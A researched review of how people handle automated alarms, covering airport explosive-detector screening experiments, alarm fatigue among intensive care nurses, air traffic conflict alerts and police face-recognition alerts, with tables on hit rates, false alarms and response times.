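In the 2018 experiments, screeners using on-screen clearance had dismissed many true alarms on bare explosives. The detector in those experiments used a single X-ray view, and aviation authorities wanted to know whether the same would happen with the multi-view machines that are more common at airports. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested this with 122 screeners and three simulated detectors. The first resembled a multi-view machine then in use. The second produced fewer false alarms but also fewer hits. The third represented a current machine that the airport switches on for only a quarter of bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk, in the hope that the uncertainty deters attackers.

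| Simulated detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV | Alarms upheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current machine | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

With the current multi-view machine, screeners still dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. They caught 79–88% of complete bombs with each of the three detectors, including one that flagged only 21% of them, so they needed little help from the detector on these. They upheld alarms on complete bombs more often than alarms on bare explosives, which means they followed the detector least on the threats they found hardest to see themselves.

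With on-screen clearance, screeners dismissed most false alarms, as airports want. CASRA reports that they sent about the same share of harmless bags to a search whether the detector's false-alarm rate was 20% or 5%. That share was only a little higher than without a detector. Screeners also upheld a larger share of true alarms than of false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random.

Huegli and colleagues interpret the dismissed alarms as a strong cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore true alarms after many false ones. The last column of the table, where screeners seem to match their answers to the PPV, is weak evidence for this because it combines true and false alarms, so it would change with the PPV even if the screeners' behaviour stayed the same. A screener who always upholds 80% of true alarms and 10% of false ones will uphold 45% of all alarms when the PPV is 50% and 31%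 when it is 30%, which is close to the figures in the table. The loss of half the true alarms on bare explosives is stronger evidence, though screeners may have dismissed some of them because bare explosives look harmless.

The 2022 results are similarly ambiguous. Screeners upheld fewer true alarms when devices were in packed bags than when they were in trays, and Huegli and colleagues suggest that they had trouble recognising which alarms were true. However, their d′ on flagged images was almost the same for bags (1.30) as for trays (1.33), which suggests that they were only more reluctant to uphold any alarm. Under d_a, with a slope of 0.5, they do appear worse at telling true alarms from false ones when devices were in bags (0.76) than in trays (0.97). Telling screeners to uphold more alarms could recover many true ones if reluctance is the main problem, but if they cannot see the difference,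 they would need better images or a search of the bag.

Huegli and colleagues, who ran the 2020 experiment, propose giving screeners clear instructions whenever the PPV is below 50%. In CASRA's account, the instruction is to send every flagged bag to a search. This effectively turns on-screen clearance into automatic referral, and at a real checkpoint it would apply to nearly every detector. Airports raise the base rate by projecting stored images of prohibited articles into the images of passengers' bags and by sending testers through with simulated threats, but even then only about 1–2% of the images show an explosive. At a base rate of 2%, the current machine in the table has a PPV of 8%, and the one with fewer false alarms has a PPV of 20%. A detector with 80% hits would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.6% for half of its alarms to be real.

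### Missing and misplaced alarms

Automatic referral does not help screeners catch a bomb that raises no alarm. In the 2022 experiment, screeners missed 60% of the unflagged bombs when devices were in trays and 82% when devices were in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to screeners relying too much on the absence of an alarm. The experiment cannot confirm that explanation, though it may be right. The group without a detector caught fewer bombs than the group that had one and saw the same trays, so it must have missed roughly half of the bombs or more. The 60% miss rate may therefore be due more to how hard the bombs were to see than to reliance on the detector. For packed bags, there was no comparison group without a detector. The percentages are also rather rough, because each screener saw only four unflagged bombs.

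The researchers nevertheless want screeners to keep inspecting every image, including for bombs. This is sensible whatever caused the misses, because screeners still caught 18% of the bombs that the detector had passed in packed bags, and most of those it had passed in the 2025 experiment, where the bombs were easier to see.

A detector can also raise an alarm about the wrong object. If it puts a red frame around something harmless in a bag that has a knife elsewhere, the screener may examine the framed area, decide that it is not explosive and release the bag. Huegli and colleagues looked for this effect in 2025. They tested 112 screeners and analysed results from 99, after excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who had not finished. Each screener judged 534 images, including 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives.

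The detector flagged 48 of the bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms in every group, but the groups differed in which bags got the wrong alarms. In the first group, they appeared only on harmless bags. In the second, they appeared only on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and in the third, they were split evenly between the two kinds of bag. Screeners in the second and third groups caught about 8 percentage points fewer knives than those in the first. Detection of guns, which are larger and vary less in shape, fell less. Screeners did not take significantly longer in any group.

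The 8-point difference is hard to interpret. Knife detection was about equally low in both groups, although misplaced alarms appeared on 16 of the 32 knife images in the group where all wrong alarms were misplaced and on only 8 in the mixed group. If a misplaced alarm only drew attention away from the knife in the same image, the loss should have been about twice as large in the first group. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only misplaced wrong alarms learned to search the rest of the image, whereas those in the mixed group could not tell when they needed to. Each group had only about 33 screeners, so chance differences between the groups may also have contributed.

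CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) advises airports to tell screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm, which takes little extra effort. The journal article goes further, recommending a search of every flagged bag. This would help find knives only if the officer opens the bag and looks beyond the marked area, because an explosive trace test does not detect knives.

### Whether the search table can keep up

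Countries that keep on-screen clearance do so mainly to limit searches. Under automatic referral, a detector with a 20% false-alarm rate would send at least one bag in five to the search table, which CASRA calls impractical. Whether automatic referral is practical therefore depends on how low the false-alarm rate is.

Sterchi and Schwaninger (2016), in *A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput*, made this comparison with a computer model of a checkpoint. They used a simulation because delays at one step affect the others. A single trace test, for example, may slow the lane only if it takes an officer away from searching bags and a backlog forms. They based the model on an experiment with screeners and an analysis of checkpoint work. According to CASRA's *Science & Security March 2018* (2018), they tried 15 false-alarm rates, along with different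 groups of screeners and different durations for the trace test. They simulated 200 hours for each of 192 conditions, a total of 38,400 hours that would have taken about six years to run at a real lane.

They found that at a false-alarm rate of around 5%, staff could follow up every alarm with a trace test without slowing the checkpoint. CASRA adds that this would need no additional staff. The researchers who ran the baggage experiments rely heavily on this result because it makes their advice to search every flagged bag practical.

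Hotes and Fischer, who are outside the Swiss group, provide a partial check. On their simulated Berlin lane, they varied the share of trays sent to the search table, whether because of a machine's alarm or a screener's decision, and counted how many passengers got through in an hour.

| Trays sent to search | Passengers per hour, one search officer | Passengers per hour, two search officers |
| --- | --- | --- |
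| 4% | 155 | 164 |
| 10% | 144 | 167 |
| 16% | 78 | 145 |

At 4%, a single search officer is busy 48% of the time. At 10%, the officer is busy 94% of the time, and at 16%, all of the time. The belt for rejected trays is then full 90% of the time, and the jam can spread back to where passengers load their trays. The queueing formula from the last section predicts this sharp rise in delays. Each figure is the average of only three runs, which differed by up to 34 passengers an hour, so the small differences in the table mean little. The collapse at 16% with one officer is far too large to be due to chance.

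The two simulations are harder to reconcile than they first appear. The 5% limit covers only the detector's false alarms, and screeners also send bags to a search on their own judgment. Hotes and Fischer cite Sterchi and Schwaninger's figures for these referrals, which are 2.5–4.9% of harmless bags, depending on the screeners' training, plus about 1.2% for correct decisions. Automatic referral with a detector at the 5% limit would then send roughly 9–11% of trays to the search table, which one officer on the Berlin lane could only just manage. Sterchi and Schwaninger's more favourable result probably depends on how many staff the lane already has and on trace tests being quicker than full searches.

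The detector in the 2022 experiment would do worse, sending 13–18% of harmless items to a search under automatic referral, by the estimate above. Two search officers might cope with the lower figure, but one probably could not. With on-screen clearance and packed bags, 4% of harmless items go to a search, which one officer can handle easily, but in the experiment on-screen clearance also lost about half of the true alarms.

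### Better scanners help both arrangements

Newer checkpoint scanners use computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-ray slices. Airports and manufacturers told Huegli and colleagues in 2020 that detectors on these scanners could soon have false-alarm rates below 5%. If they do, automatic referral would become much more practical, because it would send fewer harmless bags to secondary search.

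CT may also make on-screen clearance more accurate. The best evidence comes from hold (checked) baggage, where screeners see only the bags that raised an alarm in the detectors. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 51 professional screeners judged 256 images of such bags, half of them with a bomb. One group could rotate and slice through 3D images, while the other saw the same bags from two fixed angles at the same image quality. The 3D group caught more bombs, and its false-alarm rate was not significantly different. It took significantly longer only on cluttered bags without a bomb. These screeners had no working experience with 3D hold-baggage images, so practice might increase the benefit.

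Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) suggest in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* that a fixed procedure for examining each alarm might help further. These results make on-screen clearance look better than it did with 2D images. However, the 3D experiment did not test automatic referral, so it does not show whether on-screen clearance would match it. Half of the bags in the experiment also had a bomb, which gave screeners far more reason to take an alarm seriously than they would have at work.

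Detectors are also starting to flag guns and knives. Frankfurt Airport had begun to introduce one by January 2026, and staff make the final decision, according to Future Travel Experience's *Fraport deploys intelligent AI-powered technology for monitoring at aviation security checkpoints* (2026). Bielby (2026) reports in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* that another such system gained European certification in April 2026, including for lanes where screeners view only the images with alarms.

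A detector for guns and knives could reduce the harm from misplaced alarms, because a knife might get its own red frame. But it also adds false alarms, and the bags it flags would need the same search table as the others. If an explosives detector and a knife detector each had a 5% false-alarm rate on different bags, automatic referral would send 10% of harmless bags to a search, on top of any that screeners referred themselves. An airport might then choose to refer explosives alarms automatically and let screeners clear the others. How screeners work with these detectors is still unclear. CASRA has run an eye-tracking experiment on this, but its *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) says the data analysis was unfinished in June 2025.

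### From the simulator to the checkpoint

Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, is an author of all four cabin baggage studies, which report five experiments. CASRA's business is training screeners, so it has no obvious commercial reason to recommend that machines overrule them. The greater concern is that nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the comparison. The 2022 and 2025 experiments each took place at a single airport, so national training rules may also have affected the results.

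The screeners worked at a simulator in a quiet room, without passengers waiting for their bags. At a real checkpoint, pressure from passengers could make them dismiss alarms more quickly, or knowing that a bomb could kill people could make them more careful. The 15-second limit does not seem to have been the main difficulty, at least for the bombs in the 2025 experiment, which screeners typically judged in a little over three seconds.

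The base rates were also too high. Bombs appeared in 4.2% of the images in 2022 and 12% in 2025, and the rates for the 2020 detectors imply 8–9%. At work, bombs appear in only 1–2% of images, even counting the projected images and the testers. Huegli and colleagues expect screeners to detect less when threats are rarer, and a lower PPV gives screeners more reason to doubt an alarm. Both effects would probably make on-screen clearance miss more bombs than it did in the experiments. But when bombs are rarer, automatic referral also requires more searches of harmless bags for each extra bomb it finds, so the lower base rate doesn't show which arrangement is better value.

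None of the experiments tested an automatic referral that screeners could cancel, which would be closer to an automated decision with human override. The formula from the last section gives a rough idea of its effect. If screeners looked at every referral for packed bags and cancelled the ones they now dismiss, the share of bombs sent to a search would drop from 80% back to 39%. If they had time to look at only a fifth of the referrals, the share would be about 71%. Such an override would save searches but bring back the misses that automatic referral avoids.

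The experiments count a bomb as caught once the bag is sent to be searched, but the officer at the search table still has to find it. Automatic referral moves the judgment about an alarm from the screener to this officer, who has better evidence and more time but also sees a long run of harmless bags. If those bags made the officer less thorough, automatic referral would lose some of its advantage. To cancel the advantage completely, the search would have to become about half as effective for bombs hidden in devices in packed bags, but only a tenth less effective for the easier bombs in the 2025 experiment.

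## Why reviewers dismiss true alarms

Many people dismiss true alarms when most alarms are false, as the screeners did with about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz gave this tendency its usual name in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In Breznitz's experiments, people who were warned of an electric shock that was then cancelled reacted less strongly to the next warning. Breznitz concluded that each false alarm reduces a warning system's credibility. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, also reports that a high share of false alarms makes people less likely over time to act ahead of a hazard.

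Reviewers who trust an alarm less may dismiss it more readily when they examine it, which lowers h, the share of true alarms they uphold. They may also put off examining it, which lowers a, the share of alarms they examine in time. Delay causes real cases to be missed only if unexamined alarms lapse, whereas readier dismissal does so even if the machine's action stands by default.

### Answering alarms as often as they are true

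Most people seem to respond to an alarm about as often as it is right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their participants did this, responding about half the time to an alarm that was true half the time. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none. Psychologists call the first pattern probability matching, and it also occurs in other kinds of choices. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe a general human tendency to spread choices across options even when this lowers the total reward.

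Matching, or responding to alarms only as often as they are true, is a poor policy when the alarms all look alike. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Someone who sheltered for a random quarter of the warnings would be unsheltered during three quarters of the tornadoes that forecasters had correctly predicted.

Suppose a reviewer gets 100 alarms, 20 of them true, and cannot tell the true ones from the false ones. Upholding a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 point. The table shows the total penalty when dismissing a true alarm carries a penalty of 50 points and when it carries a penalty of 2.

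| Policy | True alarms dismissed | False alarms upheld | Cost if a miss costs 50 | Cost if a miss costs 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uphold every alarm | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Uphold a random 20% | 16 | 16 | 816 | 48 |
| Dismiss every alarm | 20 | 0 | 1,000 | 40 |

When misses are expensive, matching costs ten times as much as upholding everything. When they are cheap, it still costs more than dismissing everything. If M is the cost of a miss, C the cost of upholding a false alarm and r the share of alarms upheld, the average cost per alarm is

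PPV · (1 − r) · M + (1 − PPV) · r · C.

This is linear in r, so its minimum is always at r = 0 or r = 1. Upholding every alarm is better than dismissing every alarm when M/C is greater than (1 − PPV)/PPV. This threshold is 4 in the example and about 55 for the invented airport scanner. A missed bomb is surely more than 55 times as bad as a needless bag search, so an officer who could learn nothing from the image should uphold every alarm, provided staff can search all the flagged bags.

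Real reviewers can usually learn something by looking. They should then uphold the alarms with the strongest evidence, and require more evidence when the PPV is lower. Suppose 5% of alarms are true and a reviewer's d′ on flagged items is 1.3, about what the screeners achieved for bombs hidden in electrical devices. If a miss is as bad as a needless stop, the threshold that minimizes expected harm upholds only 5% of the true alarms and 0.2% of the false ones. If a miss is 100 times worse, it upholds 97% of the true alarms and 73% of the false ones. Dismissing many true alarms can therefore be reasonable, but it is a mistake when reviewers respond to how few alarms are true and overlook how much harm a miss would do.

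The overall share of alarms upheld is weak evidence of matching, as it was for the airport screeners, because a perfect reviewer would also uphold 20% of the alarms in the table. Many studies of alarm response lack the separate counts for true and false alarms needed to tell whether reviewers are matching.

### What false alarms do while the alarm is silent

Joachim Meyer distinguished two habits that are often both called "trust". In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to hold back as long as there is no alert. In principle, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance. A nurse whose monitor often beeps for no reason but has never missed an emergency has good reason to doubt the beeps, but no reason to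 suspect an emergency when the monitor is silent.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. They had 32 students use a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read and required some mental arithmetic. One group of eight worked without help, and the other three groups had a voice alert. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a failure. Students with an imperfect alert knew in advance which kind of error it would make.

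| Alert | True alarms | False alarms | Failures the alert missed | Students' d′ | Seconds to report a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 |

The two imperfect alerts were each right in 60% of trials, but only the one that gave false alarms made students significantly worse at detecting failures than having no alert. Even when that alert was right, students took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect alert.

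The reviewers dismissed few true alarms. They upheld 93% of the true ones and 35% of the false ones, so their responses were far from random. False alarms mostly slowed them down, probably because they read the gauge again before answering. A delay of a couple of seconds would hardly matter at a baggage belt, but rechecking in a hospital can mean walking down a corridor.

False alarms also reduced reliance. The alert prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick while the alert was silent. But their tracking in silent periods was clearly worse than that of students with the perfect alert. Misses did not reduce compliance, since students answered the alert prone to misses as fast as a perfect one when it sounded.

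Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that 72 alarms are more disruptive than 8, whatever their quality. Another is that people notice false alarms at once but may not notice misses, so false alarms may lead them to see the whole device as faulty. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Each group also had only seven or eight students, so the lack of a significant difference between the miss-prone alert and no alert is weak evidence that the miss-prone alert did no harm. The result still matters for human-cleared alarms because reviewers usually have other work, which false alarms seem to slow even between alarms.

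A well-known rule of thumb is that an alert that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no alert. The rule comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), a review that pooled results from 20 studies. People could avoid the harm by ignoring a bad alert, but Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on one even when they would do better without it.

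The 70% figure is a rough guide at best. In the gauge experiment, two alerts with the same 60% reliability had quite different effects. Reliability can also be high when events are rare, even if almost all alarms are false. The invented scanner gives the right answer for 95% of bags, well above 70%, although only 1.8% of its alarms are true. A scanner that never raised an alarm would be right for 99.9% of bags. The pooled studies mostly used events far more common than bombs or cardiac arrests, so the figure is of little use for judging detectors of rare events. PPV and the hit rate are more useful figures to ask a vendor for.

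### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have the most field data on the problem. A bedside monitor sounds when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a limit, and a nurse has to decide whether the alarm needs a response. These are human-cleared alarms that lapse, because the monitor takes no further action if nobody comes.

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which works out to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

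Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types against the stored signals and judged 88.8% to be false. The share varied from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes, to 97% for one type of slow rhythm. One patient produced 45% of these alarms because the heart signal was faint in most of the electrodes. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

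True alarms often needed no action either. The nurse scientists confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but 334 of them came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the remaining 168 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment, so a nurse who heard every ventricular tachycardia alarm that month would have had to pick those 12 out of 3,861. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

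Some nuisance alarms were easy to prevent. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat at 130 to 135 beats a minute, just over the alarm limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit to 150 or silenced the message about the rhythm, and the monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Ignoring an alarm can be fatal. Drew and colleagues describe a death that made the news in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave repeated low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Government investigators blamed alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitised to alarms. Cases like this show that alarm fatigue happens, but not how often, or whether false alarms caused it.

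### Do more false alarms make nurses slower?

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) examined whether nurses respond more slowly after more nonactionable alarms. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for 210 hours, and classed an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Among alarms about the patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on an ordinary ward. The table shows how many minutes nurses took to look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm, by the number of nonactionable alarms from that patient in the previous two hours.

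| Nonactionable alarms in two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses typically took ten times as long to respond after 80 alarms as after fewer than 30, though only 27 intensive care alarms fell in the highest category. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. These results fit the cry-wolf effect, but they also fit other explanations. Patients who set off many alarms may also make their nurses busier, and the study was too small to adjust for workload. Nurses who have just checked a restless baby several times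 may also have good reason to think that another kick set off the next alarm.

A larger study at the same hospital makes deliberate filtering look more likely. HealthDay's *Nurse, What's Taking So Long?* (2017) reports that researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children, and that the nurses took 10.4 minutes or more to respond to half of all alarms. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and nurses answered those in about a minute on average. None of the delays harmed a patient. Bonafide, who led the study, said the nurses were doing "a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important". They responded faster to children with complex illnesses and to those who had needed help after an earlier alarm. They typically took 6 minutes when no parent was in the room and 12 when one was, presumably because they expected a parent to call if something was wrong.

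Filtering does not fully explain the nurses' response times, which also depended on factors unrelated to whether an alarm was true. Nurses slowed down a little with each hour of a shift, and those with several patients were slower than those with one. The study also had only 50 actionable alarms, too few to rule out occasional serious mistakes. If nurses badly mishandled one actionable alarm in 50, there would be about a 36% chance that a study of this size would include no such cases.

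A smaller study at another children's hospital, where observers followed nine nurses for 61 hours, shows more clearly how nurses decide. According to Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019), 45 alarms went off while the nurse was outside the patient's room. The nurses went in for 15 of them, two thirds of which needed nothing further, and said the other 30 did not require a visit. The nurses may have described their decisions too favourably, but by their account they judged each alarm rather than failing to hear it.

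Judging an alarm from a distance is easier when the sound carries some information. In the 2015 Philadelphia study, the message on a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor". Swedish emergency departments use different sounds for different levels of severity. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three of these departments over two months. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms in 11 seconds and the less severe ones in 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of less than a second for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the less severe ones.

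That is what sensible triage would look like, and it agrees with the experiment described earlier, in which students checked more true alarms and fewer false ones once the alarms were graded. But the Swedish researchers could not tell which alarms were true, and confirming an alarm at the bedside silences it even if the person confirming it has not looked carefully at the patient. One nurse they interviewed brought up "the boy who cried wolf" unprompted. The departments also had more staff on duty when there were more alarms, which may have hidden some of the strain.

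### Turning the alarms down

If false alarms make nurses slower, removing them should improve responses. The simplest way is to delay the alarm after the monitor detects a problem. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009) describes a study of a medical intensive care unit where each room had about six alarms an hour, and 23% of the alarms led to action within five minutes. The researchers calculated that a 19-second delay would have removed 67% of the alarms that staff ignored or that did no good.

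Newer data from a Kenyan newborn unit suggest an even larger effect. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but it would also have made every remaining alarm, including the real emergencies, start 30 seconds later. That may be worthwhile for a slow fall in blood oxygen, particularly if nurses then come minutes sooner, but it is not when the heart has stopped. A hospital therefore needs different delays for different alarms.

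Hospitals can also widen the alarm limits. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review of the intensive care literature, reports that moving the limits by 15% cut nonactionable alarms by 43% without compromising safety. Staff on Boston Medical Center's cardiac unit widened the default heart-rate limits, let nurses tailor the settings to each patient, and raised the remaining heart-rate alarms from "warning" to "crisis". *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that weekly alarms fell from 87,823 to 9,967 and that the hospital attributed no adverse events to the change. In PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, the hospital's head of clinical engineering says staff responded more to the remaining alarms.

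The Boston result is encouraging, but it compares one unit before and after a campaign that everybody there knew about. Serious events are also rare, so a few weeks without one prove little. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* (2024), a review of continuous monitoring, summarises somewhat stronger evidence from a project with 736 neurological and neurosurgical patients. Staff adjusted the alarm limits four times until they had 2.3 alarms per patient per day. There were then fewer calls to the emergency team, fewer transfers to intensive care and fewer unplanned deaths than in the five months before the monitoring system arrived, although only the drop in emergency team calls was statistically significant. This shows that a system with very few alarms can coexist with good results, but the comparison is with having no such system, so it does not show what effect the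 adjustments had.

Other hospitals gained less. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default alarm settings in a cardiac intensive care unit and trained its nurses, but concluded in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* that this was not enough to improve alarm fatigue. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports better results from a handbook for intensive care nurses. The share of alarms that were false fell from 79.5% to 48.9%, while the share that nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. If nurses had matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, the increase should have been about 31 percentage points instead of 8. Habits may take longer to change than settings, or nurses may have had other reasons for not responding, such as being with another patient.

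The trial with the strongest design studied a different kind of alarm. Many hospitals put pressure pads on the beds and chairs of patients at risk of falling, to alert staff when they get up. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier observations that 52% of these alarms are false and that a nurse who is not already in the room takes 65 seconds on average to arrive. By then, a patient who was going to fall has probably fallen. The researchers randomly assigned 18 wards in Melbourne to cut back on the alarms or stop using them, at different times over ten months, and counted the falls.

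Before the trial, the hospitals agreed to accept up to 2 extra falls per 1,000 patient-days in exchange for fewer alarms. Wards told to cut back had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 patient-days, and the upper limit of the statistical range was just under 2, which met the agreed limit. Wards told to stop had an estimated 0.90 more, with an upper limit of 3.68, so a harmful increase remained possible. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less. Wards told to cut back reached the "reduced" level in only 22 of 45 monthly checks, and wards told to stop reached zero use in 29 of 45, so the two policies differed less in practice than their names suggest.

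Unlike most alarm studies, this one measured the harm that the alarms were meant to prevent. Its results support removing some alarms, but not assuming that removal has no downsides. It did not directly test the cry-wolf effect, because the researchers did not measure whether staff answered the remaining alarms faster.

### Controllers who did not stop believing

Air traffic controllers seem to cope with false alarms better than the theory predicts. Their software raises a conflict alert when it projects that two aircraft will come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at several American control centres and found that 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or answer them late, and their aircraft did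 not lose the required separation more often.

This is partly because controllers often did not need the alert. They watch the same radar data that the software uses, and in many cases they had turned or climbed an aircraft before the alert sounded. When an alert confirms what a controller already knows, losing trust in it cannot do much harm. A nurse outside the room has no comparable view of the patient. The students with the awkward gauge could see the raw data, but reading it took effort they needed for the other task.

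*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, and that many of these were very brief. An alert may not need a response if it disappears by itself, and it doesn't need one if the controller has already corrected the problem. Unanswered alerts are often taken as proof of alarm fatigue in hospitals, and by that measure these controllers would have looked badly fatigued.

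More than half of the alerts in the reassuring 2009 American study were true, a far higher share than for most hospital monitors or any explosives detector. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that in one part of West African airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. With only two true alerts in that time, controllers get almost no practice at answering one, so it would be rash to assume that the American finding applies there.

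### Officers who upheld the wrong matches

Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction. When police use live face recognition, software compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist of wanted people, and an alert shows officers both pictures. The officers usually have only seconds to decide whether to stop the person before they walk out of reach. Like an alarm from a hospital monitor, this is a human-cleared alarm that lapses if nobody acts.

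Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London Metropolitan Police's facial recognition trials for an independent report published in 2019. The software produced 42 alerts that the researchers could assess. Officers dismissed 16 and upheld 26. They lost 4 of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 had been matched incorrectly and 8 correctly.

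Nobody established who the 16 dismissed people were. Even if every dismissal was correct, the officers upheld about half of the false alerts, whereas screeners at the airport simulator upheld about a tenth. The officers upheld 62% of all alerts, well above the share that were true, so probability matching does not explain their rate. They may have thought that a needless conversation mattered little compared with catching a wanted person, and the passer-by bore most of the inconvenience. It is also hard to tell similar-looking strangers apart using a photograph, and the officers saw each pair of faces already flagged as a match.

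The force's more recent figures are far better than those from the trials. For the year to September 2025, it reported 10 false alerts from more than three million scanned faces, and 962 arrests. Most of this improvement must be due to the software and its settings, because officers judge alerts only after the software has produced them. With so few false alerts, the share that officers uphold has little effect on the total number of wrongful stops, though it matters a good deal to the few people concerned. An officer who has seen a long run of correct matches also has less reason to doubt the next one.

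## Why people watching an automatic system override too little

When a machine decides and a human can override it, a reviewer who does nothing in effect accepts the machine's decision. To change the outcome, the reviewer must notice that something may be wrong, understand what the machine is doing, decide to step in, and act before it is too late.

Suppose a scanner wrongly flags a block of cheese as an explosive and the belt diverts the bag. To correct the error, the officer has to look at the image, recognise the cheese, feel sure enough to overrule the scanner, and press a button before the bag reaches the search table. If the officer completes each step 80% of the time after completing the previous ones, overrides will correct only 41% of the scanner's errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Making any one step perfect would raise this to 51%. Training officers to judge images better therefore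 achieves little if they seldom look at them.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force suspected that radar operators missed more signals the longer they kept watch, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and responded whenever it made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then more slowly, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A telephone call during the watch restored performance, which suggests that tired eyes were not the main cause.

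People detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them. Later experiments suggest that this decline comes more from mental effort than from boredom and mind-wandering. People rate the mental workload of these tasks as high, and they finish less engaged and more distressed than they began, especially when the task is difficult. If that is right, managers should not treat an hour of supervising an automatic system as a rest from busier work.

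In *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from the half-hour limit that people cannot keep watching for unlikely faults, so an alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Plants sometimes make operators keep a log to force them to look at the instruments, but Bainbridge pointed out that an operator can copy down a reading without taking it in.

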